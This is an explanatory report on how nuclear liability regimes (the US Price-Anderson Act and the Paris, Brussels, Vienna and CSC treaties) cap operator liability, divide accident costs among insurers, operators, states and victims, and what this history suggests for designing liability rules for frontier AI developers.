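# Nuclear liability caps, who pays for catastrophes, and what this suggests for AI liability

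## What a liability cap does to the cost of an accident

Nuclear liability law determines who pays when a nuclear installation harms people or property beyond its own site. The United States passed the first such statute in 1957, and Western European governments signed the first treaty in 1960. Most countries with nuclear power have since adopted similar rules. These rules make the operator, the company or body licensed to run the installation, pay for accident damage even without proof that it was at fault. In return, many countries cap the operator's liability at a fixed sum. A few set no cap but require the operator to insure only up to a certain amount. Under either system, a severe enough accident costs more than the sum set in law, and someone other than the operator bears the rest.

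### A $100 billion accident

Suppose, using invented figures, that a reactor accident does $100 billion of damage off the site through illness, ruined farmland, empty towns and lost business. Economists call such damage an external cost because it falls on people outside the business that caused it. Internalizing the cost means making whoever creates the risk bear its expected cost, which is the damage multiplied by its probability. If the chance of this accident is one in 100,000 in any year, the expected cost is $1 million a year. An operator that bore this full cost would have to weigh it against the price of a safer plant, and the price of electricity would reflect it.

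Under the ordinary law of most countries, victims would have trouble making anyone pay for a nuclear accident. They would have to work out which of several companies had caused it, and often prove that the company had been careless, with the evidence inside a wrecked reactor. Two rules remove these obstacles. Strict liability is a duty to pay without any proof of fault. WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a fact sheet from the nuclear transport industry's association, explains that victims still have to prove that the accident caused their loss. Channelling sends every claim to the operator and none to its suppliers, so if a faulty valve started the accident, the valve maker owes the victims nothing.

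An operator may not have the money to cover its liability, so the law requires financial security, which is insurance or some other guarantee that covers it. Suppose an accident costs $100 billion, and the operator has $1 billion of insurance, a liability cap of $10 billion, and assets worth $15 billion. The insurer pays the first $1 billion, and the operator pays the next $9 billion from its own assets and owes nothing more. The remaining $90 billion is the residual cost. If the government then decides to spend $30 billion on compensation, victims are left with $60 billion in uncompensated losses.

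| Who bears the $100 billion | Cap of $10 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Operator | $9 billion | $15 billion |
| State | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Victims | $60 billion | $54 billion |

With the cap, the operator and its insurer bear only a tenth of the damage, so their expected cost is $100,000 a year instead of $1 million. Economists use models to study how this affects the care an operator takes.

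In the right-hand column there is no cap, so the operator owes the full cost, but it has only $15 billion and is bankrupt after that. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it owes more than its assets and insurance can pay. Further liability has no effect on such a company. Abolishing the cap therefore moves only $6 billion of the cost off the victims. If the operator had $60 billion of assets, the same change would move $51 billion. The right-hand column applies to Germany, Japan and Switzerland, which WNTI names as countries that set no limit on the operator's liability.

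The state's $30 billion is the least certain number in the table. Sometimes a treaty or statute promises public money in advance for losses above what private parties pay, which is called a backstop. Often there is only an expectation that politicians will act. In the United States, Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and the law does not say where the money would come from, according to *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff.

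An operator still stands to lose its own plant, which is very expensive, however low its liability cap is. The liability rules exclude damage to the plant so that the insurance money goes to outsiders instead of to repairing the reactor.

### Why governments chose caps in the 1950s

Until 1954 the US government had a monopoly on nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies into the industry, but they were slow to enter. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown 2021), a study for a group of nuclear contractors, attributes much of the delay to uncertainty over liability. The firms that had built and run the wartime bomb plants had faced the same problem. They could not buy ordinary insurance against nuclear risks, so the government had often promised to cover their losses. Utilities that wanted to build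 civilian power stations had no such promise.

According to the magazine Multinational Monitor (1986), a Westinghouse vice president testified that his company would not build even a test reactor unless Congress protected it against public liability. At the hearings of May 1956, Charles Weaver, also a Westinghouse vice president, complained about the promises of liability protection that the company already held for its naval reactor work. They depended on the government having funds available, did not cover liabilities that arose after the work was over, and left out Westinghouse's suppliers.

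In 1957, private insurers offered only $60 million of cover. Congress promised another $500 million of government money, which gave the Price-Anderson Act its original limit of $560 million, according to a government paper in Gerald Ford's presidential library. The limit was therefore based on what insurers would sell and what Congress would promise, not on an estimate of what an accident would cost.

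Congress also had other designs to consider. Representative Price's first bill, in March 1956, would have had the government cover owners, builders and designers against uninsured claims, with no ceiling. Representative Cole proposed to limit a licensee's liability to twice what its plant had cost to build. The contrast shows that protecting companies and capping liability are separate choices. If the government will pay all of a company's uninsured claims, the company is already protected from them. Adding a ceiling mostly protects the Treasury, and it leaves victims to bear any damage above it. Congress knew about that gap in 1957, and its answer, in Brown's account, was that it could vote more money after a very large accident.

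The claim that nobody would build without protection came from people who stood to gain from it. But the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, agrees in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the cap helped to bring in private investment, and the Congressional Research Service calls the limits "crucial in establishing" the industry. The claim had a small test much later, when the government's power to give its own nuclear contractors new cover under the Act lapsed for a year from August 1987. The University of California still signed new contracts for three national laboratories, and two other contractors renewed theirs, but General Electric refused a project. The contractors that signed still had some protection. The university, for example, had a narrower government indemnity under another law, which General Electric had turned down. This suggests that companies could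 live with less protection than they asked for, but it is little evidence of whether they would have accepted none. These were also government contractors, which had no power stations of their own to pay for.

European governments made a similar arrangement by treaty. The preamble of the Paris Convention aims to compensate victims adequately without hindering the development of nuclear energy. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1989) prints the official commentary, which governments revised in 1982. The commentary justifies the arrangement by arguing that, under ordinary law, several companies might be liable for one accident, victims would struggle to find out which, and the company held liable would face unlimited liability that it could not fully insure. It justifies strict liability on the grounds that negligence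 would be very hard to prove in such a complex technology.

The same commentary gives two arguments for channelling. It avoids complicated lawsuits between the operator, builder and suppliers, and it saves insurance, which was scarce. In the example above, if the reactor's builder and the valve maker also each had to buy $1 billion of cover against the same accident, insurers would have to commit $3 billion instead of $1 billion, "with no benefit to victims". For the same reason, the operator normally cannot recover its payments from a supplier afterwards unless a contract allows it. If it could, suppliers would need cover after all.

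The main argument for the cap itself is again about insurance. Without a limit, operators would find it very difficult to get financial security for the worst accidents. The drafters considered lifting the cap for an operator at fault but decided against it for two reasons. First, there was little experience of running reactors, so they thought courts would find "gross negligence" hard to define and would probably read it widely. Second, they thought unlimited liability could easily ruin the operator without adding much to what victims received. Under the 1982 text, the cap holds even if the operator caused the damage on purpose.

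The right-hand column of the table shows the argument from ruin, which is sound for an operator whose assets are not much larger than the cap but weak for a big utility or one that a rich state owns. The argument also doesn't address how the prospect of ruin affects a company before any accident. Some governments stopped accepting this argument. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) explains that when the parties revised the treaty in 2004, they changed the operator's sum from a maximum to a minimum, partly because several of them already had unlimited liability at home. It also gives the regime an aim that the 1982 introduction had not listed, which is that operators are in the best position to keep their installations safe and should take full responsibility when they fail. It adds that the burden on them must not be excessive.

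### The objection that a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say that it spares the industry the full cost of a major accident, and so subsidizes nuclear power against other sources of electricity. In the invented example, an insurer covering the whole $100 billion would have to charge at least $1 million a year. The operator and its insurer together carry a risk worth $100,000 a year. The operator saves the other $900,000 because the state and any future victims carry the rest of the risk. This subsidy is easy to overlook because no government pays anything until there is an accident.

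Defenders reply that the system guarantees victims money that an ordinary lawsuit might never produce, or might produce years later. Both they and the critics are right, because they compare the cap with different alternatives. Compared with an operator that has insured all possible damage, a capped operator gets a benefit it doesn't pay for. But victims are better off under a cap with compulsory insurance, at least up to the cap, than they would be if an uninsured operator went bankrupt. The dispute is therefore about which alternative was available. Full insurance was not available in 1957 because nobody sold it, but that does not excuse a cap that stays low once insurers will sell more. It also leaves open whether a technology should go ahead if no one will insure it, a question the drafters of these laws had already decided in its favour.

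The objection reached the courts in the 1970s, when people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued. In March 1977 a federal district court struck the limit down. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977) summarizes the court's reasoning that the limit allowed property to be destroyed without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of nuclear accidents on only a few citizens. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1978. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978), it said the Act was meant both to protect the public and to encourage the industry, and found no breach of the plaintiffs' constitutional rights. Congress may therefore cap liability, but whether the district court was right about who bears the cost is a separate, empirical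 question.

### From 1957 to the AI proposals

Most of these dates come from WNTI's timeline.

- **1957:** The United States passes the Price-Anderson Act.
- **1960:** Western European governments sign the Paris Convention, which takes effect in 1968.
- **1963:** The Vienna Convention offers similar rules to states outside Western Europe.
- **1979:** A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melts down; payments reach about $71 million.
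- **1986:** A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, explodes and contaminates other countries.
- **1997:** Governments revise the Vienna Convention and adopt a new treaty that adds public money.
- **2004:** The Paris countries agree to raise the operator's minimum.
- **2011:** Three reactors at Fukushima, in Japan, release radioactivity, and the Japanese government has to step in with money.
- **2022:** The 2004 changes to the Paris Convention take effect.

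People who write about liability for artificial intelligence return to this history because the nuclear industry's starting position looks similar. A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, might do far more harm than it could pay for. Insurers have few past losses from which to set a price. Governments worry about the technology but still want the industry. Lawmakers in the same position in the 1950s combined strict liability, compulsory insurance and a liability cap, backed by public money, and proposals for AI borrow some or all of these parts. We can check whether they worked in the nuclear case. The treaties and the US statute set what an operator owes, and economic models predict how much care it will take when its liability is capped. Estimates of accident costs show how much the caps leave out. The compensation records of Chernobyl and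 Fukushima show who paid, and the behaviour of operators and insurers gives some idea of whether liability made anyone more careful.

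## What the Paris and Vienna treaties require

A country that joins one of the nuclear liability treaties promises to put certain rules into its own law, and accident victims then sue the operator under that law. Most of the sums in the treaties are minimums, so a country may make its operators liable for more, or for all of the damage.

All of the treaties include strict liability, channelling and compulsory financial security. They differ in the sums, the kinds of harm that count, how long victims have to sue, and which countries' residents can claim. The Paris Convention, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) looks after, has 16 members, mostly in Western Europe. At the end of 2021 they had 105 of the world's 442 operating reactors, according to the NEA's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The Vienna Convention comes from the International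 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, and is open to countries anywhere. In 1997 governments added the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), which accepts members of either treaty and countries that belong to neither.

### Paris and Brussels: €700 million, then public money

Since January 2022, countries in the Paris treaty have had to make their nuclear operators liable for at least €700 million per accident. The old minimum was 5 million special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or about €6 million in 2021. Several countries' own laws already required far more than that.

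The treaty text, in the NEA's *Unofficial Consolidated Texts of the Paris and Brussels Supplementary Conventions as Amended* (2005), allows lower liability amounts for smaller risks, down to €70 million for a low-risk installation and €80 million for transport. The UK is now considering how much operators of small reactors should be liable for. In March 2026 its government opened a consultation, *Nuclear Third Party Liability for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2026), on whether rules written for large power stations suit small reactors.

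The operator must hold insurance or another guarantee for the full minimum liability. If that guarantee fails or falls short, the country where the plant stands (the installation state) must provide the money, up to at least €700 million.

Thirteen of the 16 countries also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money. Greece, Portugal and Turkey do not. The current sums come from the 2004 protocol that amended the Brussels convention. Suppose an accident does €5 billion of damage in a Brussels country that caps its operator's liability at €700 million. The money then comes from these sources:

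| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and its insurer | €700 million | €700 million |
| Installation state | €500 million | €1.2 billion |
| All 13 governments together | €300 million | €1.5 billion |
| Nobody, under the treaties | €3.5 billion | €5 billion |

On average, victims would receive 30 cents for each euro they lost. When damage exceeds €1.5 billion, the protocol lets a country set "equitable criteria" for dividing the money, but the criteria cannot depend on a victim's nationality or where the victim lives.

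The 13 governments split 35% of their €300 million in proportion to economic output and 65% in proportion to reactor power, measured as heat. A country with 10% of the group's output and half of its reactor power would pay 36%, or €108 million. With the same output and no reactors, it would pay 3.5%, or €10.5 million. Most of the cost is therefore divided according to risk, although Denmark, Italy and Norway also contribute and have no nuclear power plants.

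A government can shift its own €500 million onto its operators, because the installation state only has to fill the gap between the operator's liability and €1.2 billion. The UK is doing this by raising its operators' liability limit, which was £140 million before 2022, to €1.2 billion over several years, according to the UK government's *Ratification of the UK's Nuclear Third-Party Liability Regime* (2022). The total available to British victims will stay at €1.5 billion as the limit rises, but operators will bear more of the cost and taxpayers less.

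The other governments must pay the €300 million once compensation reaches €1.2 billion, even if the operator has unlimited liability and still has assets. Taxpayers in Norway could therefore have to pay for an accident in Germany while the German operator was still solvent. The operator's remaining assets would be used only after that, so this layer is a small subsidy even to operators without a cap.

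### Vienna's much lower sums

The original Vienna Convention of 1963 sets the operator's minimum liability at only $5 million. It defines those dollars by their gold value on 29 April 1963, when an ounce cost $35. The minimum therefore equals about 143,000 ounces of gold, worth hundreds of millions of dollars at recent prices. A country that treats the figure as ordinary dollars sets a far lower minimum in its law than one that follows the gold price.

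The 1997 *Protocol to Amend the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* sets the new minimum at 300 million SDR, which was worth about $411 million or €370 million in May 2020. However, the installation state may cap the operator's liability at 150 million SDR if it promises public money for the other half. In the last section's $100 billion accident, an operator with this cap would bear about 0.2% of the damage.

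The protocol lets member countries raise these sums. If a third of them ask, the members meet, and two-thirds of those voting can adopt a higher limit. They must consider the risk, changes in the value of money, and how much cover insurers can sell. A new limit binds only the countries that accept it, so a government can keep a lower cap. The Paris Convention doesn't adjust its sums automatically either. Its members consult every five years on whether to raise them, and inflation has reduced the value of the €700 million agreed in 2004.

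### The CSC's international fund

The CSC is mainly a way of adding money from other countries. The installation state first has to make sure that 300 million SDR is available, from its operator or partly from public funds. If claims exceed that, all the member governments contribute. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* builds the fund in the following steps:

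1. Each country pays 300 SDR for every megawatt of heat that its reactors are licensed to produce.
2. The members add another 10% of that total and divide it according to what each pays towards the United Nations budget.
3. No country except the installation state pays more than a certain percentage of the whole, which is its UN budget percentage plus 8 points. The allowance rises slightly once the members' reactors pass 625,000 megawatts.

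The fund comes to 330 SDR per megawatt of the members' combined reactor capacity, before the limit on each country's share. The treaty needed at least five countries with a combined 400,000 megawatts to take effect, and at that capacity the fund would be 132 million SDR. A member with 30,000 megawatts of reactors, about ten large ones, and 5% of the members' combined UN contributions would then owe 9 million SDR for its reactors and 0.6 million for its UN share. A country with the same UN share and no reactors would owe only the 0.6 million.

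The fund grows as more countries join. The IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide to the 1997 texts, estimates that it could reach about 300 million SDR with widespread membership, which would double the money available. Under the formula, that would take about 909,000 megawatts of reactor capacity. The limit in the last step protects a country with very many reactors from paying for almost everyone else's accidents. The United States, with a UN share of 22%, would pay at most 30%. Other members do not cover the excess, so the limit makes the fund smaller.

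Half of the CSC fund is open to all victims. The other half is reserved for transboundary damage, meaning harm suffered outside the installation state, to the extent that the open half has not paid for it. If the fund were 132 million SDR, victims in the installation state could not claim 66 million of it. Countries without reactors therefore have a reason to join, since they pay little and have first claim on half of the money. The reservation lapses if the installation state has guaranteed at least 600 million SDR of its own for all victims without discrimination.

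The CSC also lets the installation state pass a law to recover the public money from an operator at fault. The operator's strict liability would still determine how quickly victims are paid, but a careless operator would bear more of the cost than a careful one. However, the treaty doesn't require such a law, and the state would recover little from an operator that the accident had already financially ruined.

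The table compares the minimums. For the CSC it shows the rules for countries that belong to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention.

| Treaty | Operator's minimum | Public money | Years to sue for injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, since 2022 | €700 million | Only if the operator's guarantee falls short | 30 |
| Paris with Brussels | €700 million | Up to a total of €1.5 billion | 30 |
| Vienna, 1963 | $5 million at its 1963 gold value | None beyond the operator's sum | 10 |
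| Vienna, 1997 | 300 million SDR, or 150 million with public money | Up to a total of 300 million SDR | 30 |
| CSC | 300 million SDR, or 150 million with public money | International fund on top of 300 million SDR | 10 |

### Countries that set no limit

None of these treaties requires a country to cap its operators' liability. Germany and Switzerland belong to the Paris Convention without a cap, and Japan belongs to the CSC without one. Because insurers do not sell unlimited cover, the treaties let such countries limit the insurance that operators must carry. The limit must be at least €700 million under Paris and 300 million SDR under the revised Vienna Convention and the CSC.

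Above the insured sum, victims depend on the operator's own assets. The installation state's duty to pay also ends at the treaty sum, even where the operator's liability is unlimited. The treaties therefore guarantee about the same amount of money whether or not a country caps liability.

### Which losses count

Every treaty covers death, injury and damage to property. After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, governments added other losses, because evacuation, lost business and clean-up had turned out to be a large part of the cost. The revised texts now include:

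- economic losses that follow from an injury or from damaged property;
- the cost of restoring a contaminated environment, if someone actually does it or is going to;
- income that people lose because they can no longer use the environment, such as a fisherman's when the authorities close a fishery;
- preventive measures such as evacuation, and any damage that these cause.

The law of the court that hears the case decides how far each of these losses counts. A hotel that loses its guests might be able to claim after an accident in one country but not after the same accident in a neighboring country. The 1997 Vienna text and the CSC also allow claims for other economic losses if the court's general liability law does. All of the texts leave out some real costs, such as the damage to a contaminated forest that no one earned money from and no one cleans up, although people may have valued it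 highly.

Under the 1997 Vienna text, no one is liable for a loss that national law could have counted as nuclear damage but did not, so the victim cannot sue anyone else instead. A narrow definition of nuclear damage works like a cap in that it reduces what the operator owes, even when claims are below the liability limit.

### People who fall ill decades later

Radiation can cause cancer many years after exposure, but the 1963 Vienna Convention gives victims only ten years from the accident to sue, as the older Paris text did. The revised Paris and Vienna texts keep the ten-year limit for property and other losses but allow thirty years for death and injury. The CSC's own rules, which apply to countries outside Paris and Vienna, allow ten years for all claims. Under any of the treaties, countries may allow longer if insurance or public money covers the extra period.

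A five-year-old who is exposed to radiation from an accident and develops cancer at thirty would still have five years left to sue under the revised Paris rules. Under the 1963 Vienna rules, her right to sue would have ended when she was fifteen, unless her country's law gave her longer. If the cancer appeared at forty, she would be too late under the revised texts as well. National law can also require her to claim within three years of when she learned, or should have learned, of the damage and the operator responsible. She would also have to prove that the accident caused her cancer, which is very difficult for a disease with many other causes.

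A cancer patient who sues decades after a nuclear accident can be paid only if there is money left. The 1997 Vienna text gives priority to death and injury claims when there is not enough for everyone, but it also provides that injury claims brought after the first ten years cannot reduce what earlier claimants receive. A company that claimed for a ruined warehouse in the second year would therefore be paid ahead of a cancer patient who sued in the twenty-fifth. The revised Paris text does not rank injury claims behind others if they are brought within thirty years, but it leaves the sharing of the money to national law and does not require anyone to reserve some for late claims.

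The IAEA's guide describes the time limits as a compromise between insurers, who do not want to hold reserves for decades against claims they cannot estimate, and late victims, whom it would be unreasonable to leave with nothing. Like a cap, a time limit lowers the operator's expected cost from an accident, and it excludes from liability the harms that are hardest to count.

### War and natural disaster

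An operator owes nothing if the accident is directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. Victims then also get nothing from the state's guarantee under the Paris Convention, which covers only claims they have established against the operator, or from the Brussels money, which covers only damage for which the operator is liable. They depend on whatever their governments choose to give them. This became a practical risk in March 2022, when Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The exemption does not list terrorism, so an operator would normally still have to pay after a terrorist attack.

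The CSC's rules for countries outside Paris and Vienna also exempt the operator after a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", unless national law provides otherwise. The revised Paris and Vienna texts contain no such exemption. The exemption weakens internalization, because an operator that owes nothing after an exceptional flood or earthquake has less reason to spend money on protection, such as a higher flood wall.

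### What foreign victims can claim

When an accident crosses a border, all claims normally go to one court in the country where it happened. If a French accident contaminated a German farmer's land, he would have to sue in France, under French rules on which losses qualify for compensation. He would have the same rights as a French farmer, and every other member country would have to enforce the judgment without hearing the case again. Under the revised texts, his government could also sue on his behalf if he agreed. The IAEA's guide gives the reason for a single court, which is that several courts in different countries could hardly divide a limited sum fairly.

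Under this arrangement, foreign victims lose the chance to sue at home, where they know the language and the law may be more generous. In return, they avoid arguments over jurisdiction that could take years. The treaties do not change general international law, so a government may still bring its own claim against the installation state, but it would need a legal basis outside the treaties.

Whether victims can claim, and from which funds, depends partly on where the damage occurs and which treaties their country has joined. The original Paris Convention covered only damage in member countries, unless the installation state's law was more generous. The revised text also covers damage in countries without nuclear installations, in Vienna countries that share a linking treaty with the installation state, and in other nuclear countries whose law offers equivalent benefits in return. Luxembourg,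 for example, signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it. Since it has no nuclear installations, its residents could now claim after an accident in France. They could claim from the first €700 million but not from the Brussels layers above it, which cover only damage in Brussels countries and damage at sea to those countries' nationals and ships. The same limit applies to residents of Greece, Portugal and Turkey, which belong to the Paris Convention but not to the Brussels Convention.

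By default, the 1997 Vienna text covers damage wherever people suffer it. The country where the installation is located may exclude damage in non-member countries that have nuclear installations and do not offer equivalent benefits. According to the IAEA's guide, it is unclear whether victims in non-member countries have any claim under the 1963 text.

The largest gap is that some nuclear countries have joined none of the treaties. WNTI lists China, South Korea and South Africa among them, though their national laws contain similar principles. If an accident in South Korea contaminated part of Japan, no treaty would settle which country's courts should hear the case, which law would apply or who had to pay. Japanese victims might win in a Japanese court and then be unable to collect in Korea. Conversely, Chinese residents could claim under the Paris Convention after a European accident only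 if Chinese law offered European victims equivalent benefits.

### The reforms after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union belonged to none of the treaties in 1986, so Chernobyl's foreign victims had no claim under them. The accident also drew attention to a gap between the Paris and Vienna treaties, because victims in a country that had joined one had no claim under either for an accident in a country that had joined the other. The Joint Protocol of 1988 links the treaties and gives such victims a claim if both countries have joined it. It would not have helped Chernobyl's victims, because it only covers accidents in countries that belong to one of the two treaties.

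The 1997 and 2004 texts then revised the treaties themselves, raising the liability amounts, widening the list of losses, giving injured people thirty years to claim and covering damage in more countries. Governments were slow to accept these changes, which limited their effect. In December 2021 the Vienna Convention had 43 members, but only 15 countries had accepted its 1997 revision. The CSC, adopted in 1997, took effect only in April 2015.

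The 2004 revision of the Paris Convention took almost 18 years to enter into force, for reasons the NEA sets out. Some of its rules on courts fall within the European Union's exclusive powers, so the EU required its member states to ratify together, and one slow parliament could hold up the rest. Governments also needed operators to be able to buy the higher cover before they made it compulsory, but insurers objected to covering environmental restoration, preventive measures, and injuries that appeared up to thirty years later.

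Insurers eventually agreed to cover all of this except the late injuries, which some other guarantee now covers in most Paris countries. The delay is evidence for the drafters' original argument that insurance limits how much liability a government can impose in practice. But it can also be read as a choice, since governments could have provided the missing guarantees themselves much earlier, as many finally did for the late injuries, and charged operators for them.

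### Who belongs in 2026

The treaties are still gaining members. The Vienna Convention had 48 members in January 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), and Burkina Faso's assembly voted that month to join as the country planned a nuclear programme with Russia. The UK government's *Notice of commencement* (2026) records that the CSC took effect for the UK on 1 January 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Promoting Investable Nuclear Energy* (2025), counts the UK as the CSC's twelfth member and the first to join from among the parties to the revised Paris and Brussels conventions.

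The Paris Convention will still govern the operator's liability for an accident in the UK, as the UK government (2025) explained to Parliament. The main gain is with countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan, which belong to the CSC but not to Paris. Their courts must now leave claims over a British accident to the British courts, where channelling protects suppliers. The government expects this to give investors and suppliers more confidence, much the same reason Westinghouse gave Congress in 1956.

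The UK signed the Joint Protocol in 1988 but had not ratified it, according to the IAEA's February 2026 record. The CSC does not itself link its members to Vienna countries outside the CSC, so a British victim of an accident in one of those countries may still have no treaty claim.

On 13 January 2026, the CSC's members agreed to stop asking countries without reactors to pay into the fund, according to the UK government (2026). The existing rules exempt only those on the lowest UN contribution rate. The UK had not ratified the change by April. If it takes effect, only nuclear countries will pay into the fund, which will bring it a little closer to making those who create the risk pay.

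India, a member of the CSC, was the main example of a country that made reactor suppliers share the cost of an accident. Its 2010 liability act let an operator that had paid victims recover the money from a supplier of defective equipment. The CSC allows recovery only if a written contract provides for it, or from an individual who meant to cause the damage. Foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell to India while the clause on defective equipment was in force. In December 2025 the Indian parliament replaced the 2010 act with the SHANTI Act, which drops that clause and largely adopts the usual rule. The new act also opens nuclear power to private companies and keeps a cap on the operator's liability that varies with the size of the reactor.

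The United States is also a CSC member, although its law lets victims sue parties other than the operator. The treaty allows this through a clause written to fit the Price-Anderson Act. The clause applies to countries whose law, on 1 January 1995, already imposed strict liability for serious accidents, indemnified anyone other than the operator who was held liable, and guaranteed at least 1 billion SDR for a power plant.

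## What the US Price-Anderson Act requires

The Price-Anderson Act makes the operators of all large US reactors share the cost of a serious accident at any one of them. The treaties rely instead on one operator and its insurer, and then on governments.

### How the total reaches $16.3 billion

The Act applies in full to reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which includes every US commercial reactor now running. Each site must carry as much liability insurance as private companies will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies. The average site paid a premium of about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the NRC. The pool describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit (American Nuclear Insurers, *Insurance*), so claims from one accident would leave less for the next.

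When damage passes $500 million, every operator owes a retrospective premium, an equal share of the excess for each large reactor it runs. NRC rules limit this premium to $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident, according to eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* as of July 2026. The plan covers 95 reactors, the 94 in operation and a unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, operators owe a surcharge of up to 5%.

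| Source | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | $500 million | $0.50 billion |
| 95 premiums of $158.026 million | $15.01 billion | $15.51 billion |
| 95 surcharges of $7.9 million | $0.75 billion | $16.26 billion |

The liability cap is this total. No US accident, not even Three Mile Island, has used up the first layer, so no operator has had to pay a retrospective premium.

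If an accident did $5 billion of damage, the insurer would pay $500 million and operators would share the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. In the first section's $100 billion accident, each reactor would owe the full $165.9 million, and about $83.7 billion of the damage would remain uncovered.

The company that had the accident owes no more per reactor than any other company. If it runs only one reactor, it pays less than 0.2% of the $100 billion in damage. At the invented odds of one in 100,000 a year, it can expect to pay about $1,700 a year for accidents at its own reactor and, if all 95 reactors have the same odds, about $158,000 a year for accidents anywhere. The industry as a whole pays for about 16% of the damage, but 99% of what a company with one reactor expects to pay depends on how safely other companies run theirs. The company that had the accident would also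 lose its plant. The NRC requires each site to hold at least $1.06 billion of property insurance, which must go first to making the reactor safe and cleaning up the site.

Operators pay the premium in instalments of at most $24.7 million per reactor a year. All 95 reactors together would supply about $2.3 billion a year, and paying the full premium would take seven years. If victims' claims fall due faster, the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money, and later premiums repay the Treasury with interest. The NRC may also let an operator in financial difficulty pay more slowly. If an operator defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien on its plant and revenues. Taxpayers are therefore lenders to the scheme and carry some risk that an operator won't repay.

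Because the cap depends on the number of reactors in the plan, it falls whenever one leaves. The United States had 110 reactors running in 1996 and 94 in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), owners of three closed reactors plan to restart them. This would raise the cap by about $0.5 billion. The amount that victims of an accident in Pennsylvania can claim depends partly on whether a plant in Iowa is open, but not on how many people live near the reactor that failed.

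The cap also applies separately to each accident. The Congressional Research Service calculates that simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site would raise the limit to $47.8 billion, and every reactor in the country would owe three premiums. The calculation assumes the law would treat the releases as three accidents.

### What happens above the cap

The Act commits Congress to review any accident that exceeds the cap and to "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, which contains the Act, gives the President 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the uncovered damage, possible sources of money, and at least one plan for paying every valid claim.

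Congress may raise the money through a tax on nuclear operators. So although the cap stops victims from suing for more, the government can still charge the industry afterwards. However, Congress does not have to approve a plan.

After the same court finding, total payments may not exceed 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court then needs a plan for dividing the rest, and the plan must set aside suitable amounts for illnesses that may appear later. The revised Paris Convention leaves that choice to national law.

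### From federal money to industry money

Under the 1957 Act, taxpayers backed $500 million of the $560 million liability limit, or 89%. In return, the Act charged operators $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat, which would come to $90,000 for a reactor of 3,000 thermal megawatts. If the yearly odds of an accident that used the full $500 million were one in 100,000, the government's expected cost would be $5,000 a year. The fee would cover the expected cost unless the odds were worse than about one in 5,600. If the odds were anywhere near one in 100,000, the federal cover was not much of a subsidy. The larger benefit to operators was the cap, since they paid nothing for the risk of damage above $560 million.

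Congress began to withdraw the federal money in 1965, when it decided that the government's share would fall by a dollar for every dollar of required cover above $60 million. In 1975 it created a retrospective premium of between $2 million and $5 million per reactor. Each new reactor then added to the private money and reduced the government's share.

A draft of the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, which the agency's chairman approved in *SECY-21-0072* (Hanson, 2021), dates the end of this process to November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, and $160 million of insurance brought the total to the original $560 million, so federal cover for large reactors had in effect ended. Until then, the change had saved taxpayers money but had not made more money available to victims, because private money had only replaced public money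 under the same cap.

The money available to victims grew much more in 1988, when Congress raised the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor and tied it to inflation. With 110 reactors, the second layer would total $6.9 billion.

| Year | Change | Who took on more of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Government covers $500 million above $60 million of insurance | Taxpayers |
| 1965 | Federal share falls as required insurance rises | Operators, in place of taxpayers |
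| 1975 | Retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor | Operators, in place of taxpayers |
| 1988 | Maximum premium rises to $63 million | Operators, in place of victims or Congress |
| 2005 | Maximum premium rises to $95.8 million | Operators, in place of victims or Congress |
| 2024 | Extension to 2065, with more cover for government contractors abroad | Taxpayers, for accidents abroad |

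Inflation adjustments raised the amount from $95.8 million to today's $158 million. The 2024 law changed only the expiry date in the rules for power reactors, moving it from the end of 2025 to the end of 2065, as the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) explains. The expiry date matters only for new reactors, since existing ones keep their cover for as long as they operate.

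### Suppliers and legal defences

In the United States, unlike under the treaties, victims can sue the maker of a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums would pay any damages they won. Lawyers call this economic channelling, because the operators bear the cost while other companies remain legally liable. One cap covers the operator, the valve maker and everyone else involved, so victims don't get more money by suing more companies. The valve maker pays nothing in either system, although an American trial could still make its mistake public.

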